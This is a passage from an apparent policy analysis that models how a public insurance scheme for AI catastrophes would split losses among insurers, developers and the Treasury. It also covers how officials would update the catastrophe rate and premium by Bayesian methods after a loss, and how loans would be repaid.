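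The Treasury pledges the capital and lets the scheme save the whole premium. After five years the fund holds about $4 billion, ignoring interest and expenses. It would need 30 years of premiums to pay for a $40 billion catastrophe without borrowing, and about a century to fill the whole public layer. In each of the following cases, the catastrophe happens at the end of the fifth year.

### Who pays

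| Payer | $10 billion loss | $40 billion loss | $150 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Five developers together | $9.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
| Each developer | $1.9 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Public scheme's fund | nothing | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Treasury loan to the scheme | nothing | $21 billion | $81 billion |
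| Nobody | nothing | nothing | $50 billion |

A $10 billion loss is slightly worse than the typical catastrophe, and the private parties cover all of it. If the developer at fault fails and the other four take over its share, each of them owes $2.4 billion instead of $1.9 billion.

The public scheme may still have to provide cash. Suppose the law limits each developer's payments to $1 billion a year to keep the survivors solvent. In the first year, the five would then pay only $5 billion of the $9.5 billion they owe. To pay victims promptly, the scheme would have to lend its entire fund and borrow about $0.4 billion more from the Treasury.

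About one catastrophe in 12 costs $40 billion or more. At $40 billion, the public scheme owes $25 billion, which empties the fund and requires the Treasury to lend the remaining $21 billion. If the developer at fault fails, the other four owe $3.6 billion each. With the yearly limit, the Treasury would also have to advance most of the industry's share, bringing its first-year lending to about $30 billion.

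For a $150 billion loss, which about one catastrophe in 59 would exceed, the developers owe no more than they did for the $40 billion loss. The Treasury lends $81 billion, and victims are left uncompensated for $50 billion, a third of what they are owed. Raising the public layer's limit to $150 billion would have covered that shortfall, but the Treasury would have had to lend $131 billion.

### How much one catastrophe should change the estimate

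If the annual chance of a catastrophe were 1%, the chance of one in the first five years would be only 5%. The scheme may have been unlucky, or the true chance may be higher than officials assumed. Officials cannot tell which, but they can use Bayesian updating to revise their estimate by an amount that depends on how confident they were in it.

Officials begin with a range of possible rates, some more plausible than others. A common way to represent this range is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that cannot fall below zero. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, worked out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission which of these curves assumes the least beyond a chosen average. Atwood wanted a starting point that an analyst could defend against "people with various agendas", and an AI scheme would also face many such people.

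The result is a gamma distribution with a shape of 0.5. When the average is 1% a year, it carries as much information as half a catastrophe in 50 years. It is very wide, with a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about one in 25,000 and one in 26 a year. After *n* catastrophes in *t* years, the new estimate is

(0.5 + *n*) / (50 + *t*)

Five years without a catastrophe would lower the estimate from 1% to 0.91%. One catastrophe in five years would raise it to 1.5/55, or 2.7%, and it would then take another 95 years without a catastrophe for the estimate to return to 1%.

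The same sum is a weighted average. One catastrophe in five years is a rate of 20%, which gets a weight of one-eleventh, and the original 1% gets ten-elevenths. Insurers call the weight on experience credibility. According to *A Bayesian Model for Estimating Long Tailed Excess of Loss Reinsurance*, one of the world's largest reinsurers sets prices with a model of this family. The model was fitted to 35 insurers with more than 12,500 claims, and it gave most of those insurers' own records a weight above 40%.

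The reinsurer's model also allows for late claims, because a quiet recent year may only mean that customers have not reported their losses yet. An AI scheme would have the same problem, because an AI model might have caused harm during its five quiet years that no victim had yet traced to it.

Estimates move much less when insurers have more evidence. Hesselager (1993), in *A Class of Conjugate Priors with Application to Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance*, applied the method to a contract with 16 large claims in five years. The expected number of claims rose only from 3.0 to 3.1 a year, because the starting estimate carried as much weight as about 11 claims and the observed claims were close to it.

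The treatment of old evidence can change the result a lot, as estimates of nuclear accident risk show. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten core-melt accidents between 1959 and 2011, including Fukushima. With gamma updating, which gives every reactor-year equal weight, Fukushima raised the estimated accident rate by only 8%. When they let the rate fall over time as reactors became safer, Fukushima more than tripled the estimate.

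In their preferred model, which gives recent years more weight, the rate rose about 44-fold. Their abstract describes the increase as tenfold, which does not match the rates in their results. They concluded that a new accident can cancel decades of safety progress, but one accident is weak evidence for so large a change.

AI developers replace their systems much faster than utilities replace reactors, which is a good argument for giving older years less weight. If the hypothetical scheme gave each year about 19% less weight than the next, the discount that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated for nuclear power, one catastrophe in the fifth year would raise its estimate to 5.5% instead of 2.7%, and the premium would be $3.7 billion.

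### The new premium

With the estimate at 2.7%, the capital requirement rises from $12.7 billion to $33.4 billion. The expected loss rises to $173 million a year and the cost of capital to $2.0 billion, so the new premium is about $2.2 billion. Each of the five developers would owe $436 million a year, up from $165 million. If one had failed, the other four would owe $545 million each.

The formula depends on the number of catastrophes, not their cost, so the premium would rise by the same amount after the $10 billion loss, even though the public scheme paid nothing for it. Developers would object, but a $10 billion catastrophe is still a sign that catastrophes happen more often than officials thought, and a larger one might follow.

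The private insurers at the bottom would raise their price much less. A $0.5 billion policy that any catastrophe exhausts needs $0.5 billion of capital at either estimate. Its premium would rise by a quarter, from $35 million to about $44 million, while the public scheme's would rise by 165%. This comparison assumes that insurers keep selling the cover, but many stopped selling terrorism cover after September 11. Trout and colleagues expect a government layer to protect against such a sudden withdrawal, among other benefits.

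The size of a loss is also evidence, and Hesselager's method uses it to update the tail index as well as the rate. If officials' belief in an index of 1.2 is worth *k* catastrophes, then after one catastrophe costing *x* billion dollars the new estimate is

(*k* + 1) / (*k*/1.2 + ln(*x*/5))

Suppose *k* is 10, although nobody has seen ten AI catastrophes and so the confidence would have to come from somewhere else.

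| Loss | New tail index | New premium |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1.22 | $2.1 billion |
| $40 billion | 1.06 | $2.8 billion |
| $150 billion | 0.94 | $3.5 billion |

The $10 billion loss now leads to a slightly smaller increase, since it was smaller than an index of 1.2 would predict on average. If *k* were 0.5, as weak as the starting belief about the rate, a single $40 billion loss would cut the index from 1.2 to 0.6. Few officials would reprice that sharply after one event, so in practice they would choose *k* to get a premium they could defend.

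The premiums in the table are probably too low. Hesselager shows that using a single average value for the tail index underestimates expected claims, because possible low values raise them by more than possible high values reduce them.

### Repaying the Treasury

At 4%, interest on the $21 billion loan is $840 million a year. The old premium of $824 million would not cover that, so the scheme would never repay the loan. The new premium of about $2.2 billion would repay it in about 12 years.

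In those 12 years the scheme would save nothing for the next catastrophe. To repay the loan and also collect the full premium for new risks, officials would have to charge about $4.4 billion a year. Most of the $2.2 billion annual premium is a charge for the risk taxpayers bear. When the scheme uses it to repay the loan, taxpayers get their money back but earn almost nothing for having put it at risk.

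Repayment would slow if officials updated the estimate every year and no further catastrophe happened. The premium would fall to about $1.9 billion by the tenth year, and the loan would take about 14 years to repay. There is also a roughly 8% chance that another catastrophe reaches the public layer before the scheme repays the first loan.

The $81 billion loan costs $3.24 billion a year in interest, so neither premium could repay it. The debt would grow to about $110 billion in ten years with the old premium and about $94 billion with the new one. The federal flood programme is in a similar position. It has paid $6.17 billion in interest since 2005, more than twice what it has repaid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Borrowing Authority* (2026). If officials also updated the tail index and charged $3.5 billion, the AI scheme would take nearly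 70 years to clear its debt.

Repaying $81 billion over 30 years would take about $4.7 billion a year. It would be better to set in advance how much of the Treasury's money is a loan. The new premium can repay about $38 billion in that time, so the law could treat that much as a loan and the other $43 billion as a grant. Taxpayers would lose the $43 billion, but they would probably lose it even if the full amount were a loan, and the developers would know what they owed.

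### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table shows the effect of a $40 billion loss after five years on versions of the scheme that each differ from the original in one respect. "Never" means the new premium would not cover the interest.

| Change | Premium before the loss | Premium after it | Treasury loan | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $21 billion | 12 |
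| Tail index of 2 | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $24 billion | Never |
| Tail index of 1 | $1.2 billion | $3.1 billion | $19 billion | 7 |
| Three developers | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $25 billion | 13 |
| Ten developers | $0.5 billion | $1.3 billion | $8 billion | 7 |
| Interest at 3% | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $21 billion | 11 |
| Interest at 5% | $0.8 billion | $2.2 billion | $21 billion | 13 |
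| Ten times the confidence in the 1% rate | $0.8 billion | $1.0 billion | $21 billion | About 50 |

The interest rate matters least. A rate of 4% was close to the Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 forecast for ten-year government borrowing, which was 4.1% for the year and no more than 4.4% in the following decade (Collection Industry News, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*, 2026). The yield has since risen to 5.056%, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 3 December 2026). At 5%, the scheme needs only about a year longer than at 4% to repay the $21 billion. The rate matters more if officials refuse to raise the premium, because the old premium would repay the loan in about 49 years at 3% but never at 4% or 5%.

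The number of developers matters more. The table assumes that each owes at most $2.9 billion, so three developers could cover only $8.7 billion, and the public layer would have to start at $9.2 billion instead of $15 billion. Ten could cover $29 billion, which would cut the Treasury's loan to $8 billion.

If the law instead kept the industry layer at $14.5 billion, the Treasury's loan would not depend on the number of developers, but each developer's bill would, and a country cannot choose how many frontier developers it has. Three developers would owe $4.8 billion each. If the one at fault failed, the other two would owe $7.3 billion each.

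Confidence in the original rate also has a large effect. If officials treat the 1% estimate as though it were based on five catastrophes in 500 years, one more catastrophe raises it only to 1.2%, so the premium hardly changes and repayment takes about 50 years. Developers would therefore have a reason to argue, before any loss, that the original estimate was reliable.

The tail index affects the premium after the loss more than anything else in the table. Lowering it from 2 to 1 raises that premium from $0.5 billion to $3.1 billion. A lower index means more dangerous catastrophes, but it shortens the repayment because officials who expect heavy losses charge more both before and after the catastrophe.

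Officials who assume too high an index would fare worst. If they assumed 2, they would expect one catastrophe in 64 to reach $40 billion or more, but at an index of 1 it would be one in eight. After such a loss, they would have good reason to doubt their assumption. But to charge for an index of 1 at the new rate, they would have to raise the premium 17-fold, from $184 million to $3.1 billion a year, while each developer was also paying its $2.9 billion share of the loss.
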